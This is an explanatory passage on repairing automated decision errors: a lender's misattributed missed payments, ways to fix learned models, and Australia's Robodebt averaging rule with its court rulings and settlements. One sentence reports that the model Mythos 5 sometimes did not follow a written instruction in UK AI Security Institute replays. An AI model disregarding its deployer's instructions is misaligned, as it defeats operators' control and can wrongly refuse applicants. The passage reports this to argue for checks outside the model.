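Suppose the lender's records show 300 refused applicants who each had one missed payment matched in this way, and 120 of them scored from 490 to 549. The lender checks all 300 payments and finds that 40% belong to someone else, both among those 120 applicants and among the other 180. It must approve the 48 affected applicants who scored in that range. The other 72 scored below 490 and still don't qualify, but they need correct records for their next application.

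The lender can find these people only if it stored both the scores and the sources of the data. It needs the scores to tell whose result would change and the sources to tell whose missed payment to check. It could instead invite every applicant it refused to apply again, but some will have moved, and others will assume that the refusal was right.

With a learned model, a wrongly recorded missed payment may not lower everyone's score by the same amount. If the effect varies, the lender has to rerun each affected case on the original model with corrected data.

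### Repairing a learned model

With the published formula, the lender can stop counting missed payments that the bureau matched without a date of birth. A learned model, however, may have picked up the error from its training data. For example, if previous tenants' missed payments often ended up on the files of people who had just moved in, a model trained on those files could learn to treat people who move as bad risks, and it would keep doing so after the bureau had corrected every file.

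| Repair | What the lender does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Approves recent movers at 490 instead of 550 | It also approves movers who really are bad risks |
| Add an override | Sends every mover the model refuses to a loan officer | Officers have more work, and some applicants wait longer |
| Retrain | Corrects the old records and trains a new model | Some people with no connection to the fault get different decisions |
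| Edit the model | Alters the part that penalises movers | Nothing in a simple additive model; possibly a lot in a large network |
| Remove training data | Erases the influence of the false records | The model also loses any true information in them |

A lower threshold works immediately, but doesn't help the model tell which movers will repay. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found in 2021 that separate thresholds for different groups could make error rates more equal in several public-policy tasks, with little loss of accuracy. The lender would have to recheck the thresholds as its applicants changed, and separate thresholds based on race or sex could themselves be illegal.

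An override in ordinary software works every time its condition applies, but it covers only the cases somebody foresaw. A written instruction to a language model is less reliable, and Mythos 5 sometimes did not follow one in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. A lender should therefore use ordinary software to block any refusal based on an unverified payment, instead of relying only on an instruction telling its agent to check the payment.

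Retraining deals with the cause if the lender corrects the records first, but it also changes other decisions. If the old model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants and the new one is wrong about 90, the new model may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 40. Yan and colleagues showed in 2021 that developers can reduce new errors by giving extra weight to cases the old model got right. Before switching, the lender should still run both models on past applicants and look at everyone whose result changes.

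How well editing works depends on the model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Hospitals had given these patients more intensive care, so more of them survived. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it without altering the other terms.

A large language model spreads each fact across many weights. Editing methods find and change the weights most involved in recalling a fact, but the change often doesn't carry over to related questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) tested these methods under realistic conditions and found that edits succeeded about 38.5% of the time, compared with roughly 96% in earlier reports. The methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row.

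The surest way to remove the influence of training data is to retrain without it. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Faster methods adjust a finished model instead, but they often hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after a common form of compression that stores each weight in four bits. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, and the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

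A typical credit model takes little computing power to train, so retraining it on corrected records is usually the best repair. An override can protect applicants until the new model is ready. A lender that rents a language model often can't change its weights and must rely mainly on checks outside the model.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

An organisation has to accept that its system is wrong before it can make any of these repairs. Australia's government took about four years to accept this about Robodebt, an automated scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme used a simple calculation, with no machine learning.

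People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The Robodebt scheme compared their reports with the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for a whole year. If a person didn't explain a difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period. A Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in a report reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

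This example uses simplified benefit rules and invented amounts. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 in that fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while studying | 0 | 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 |
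| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 | 500 − 0.5 × 600 = 200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 2,600 |
| Benefit received | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Debt | 0 | 3,900 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to 4,290. Deanna Amato had a similar work history. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to an article by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford on Austaxpolicy.

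Anyone can follow and repeat this calculation, but it was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid argued in one case that a financial year was an "irrelevant and arbitrary period". Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but Whiteford found that, among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and between 5% and 10% of those on other payments had a stable income over the year.

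The social services department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either. An explanation could have helped, since Amato found it obvious that someone had averaged her income over the whole year. But the debt would have been unlawful even if the notice had explained it clearly.

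### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, officials manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the difference between the two sets of figures was enough to create a debt unless the person disproved it.

Many people couldn't. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to force people to respond online, and sent letters to old addresses. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some people logged on and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, with no warning that the software would then average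 it.

In September 2016, the department started sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Those rulings corrected individual debts but did not change the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency tell senior officials about such rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish important ones. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules behind automated decisions, and that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection.

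### Refunds and compensation

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* reports that the agency paid most refunds in late 2020.

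The court needed a precise description of the fault to decide whose debts were invalid. The judge, Murphy (2021), declared a debt invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied only on averaged tax data to assume a higher income than the person reported. Officials then had to sort people by how the government had calculated their debts, as the lender would have to sort its refusals by score and data source.

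Under the 2021 settlement, the government paid a further $112 million, including legal costs, to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. About 394,000 people were eligible, so the average was less than $300. Another 202,000 members of the class action got nothing, because the government had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied. The government paid most of the money in September 2022.

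The judge had found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Evidence the Royal Commission later obtained, including the 2014 legal advice, made the settlement look too small. Two members of the class action sought to appeal in 2024, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

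About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Their shares average $3,800 before deductions. Far fewer people registered than the 433,000 who had averaged debts, which shows how many people a remedy can miss if they have to apply for it.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) offered most claimants a choice between a fixed payment, with proposed amounts between $350 and $1,750, and an individual assessment. Claimants who chose the assessment could receive up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people who had died by suicide could claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt had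 contributed to the death.

SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the government had announced laws to exempt the compensation from tax and from income tests for benefits. The company that funded the appeal had asked for $71.25 million of the compensation, and in August it went to an appeals court over its payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. Payments for people who chose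 an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.
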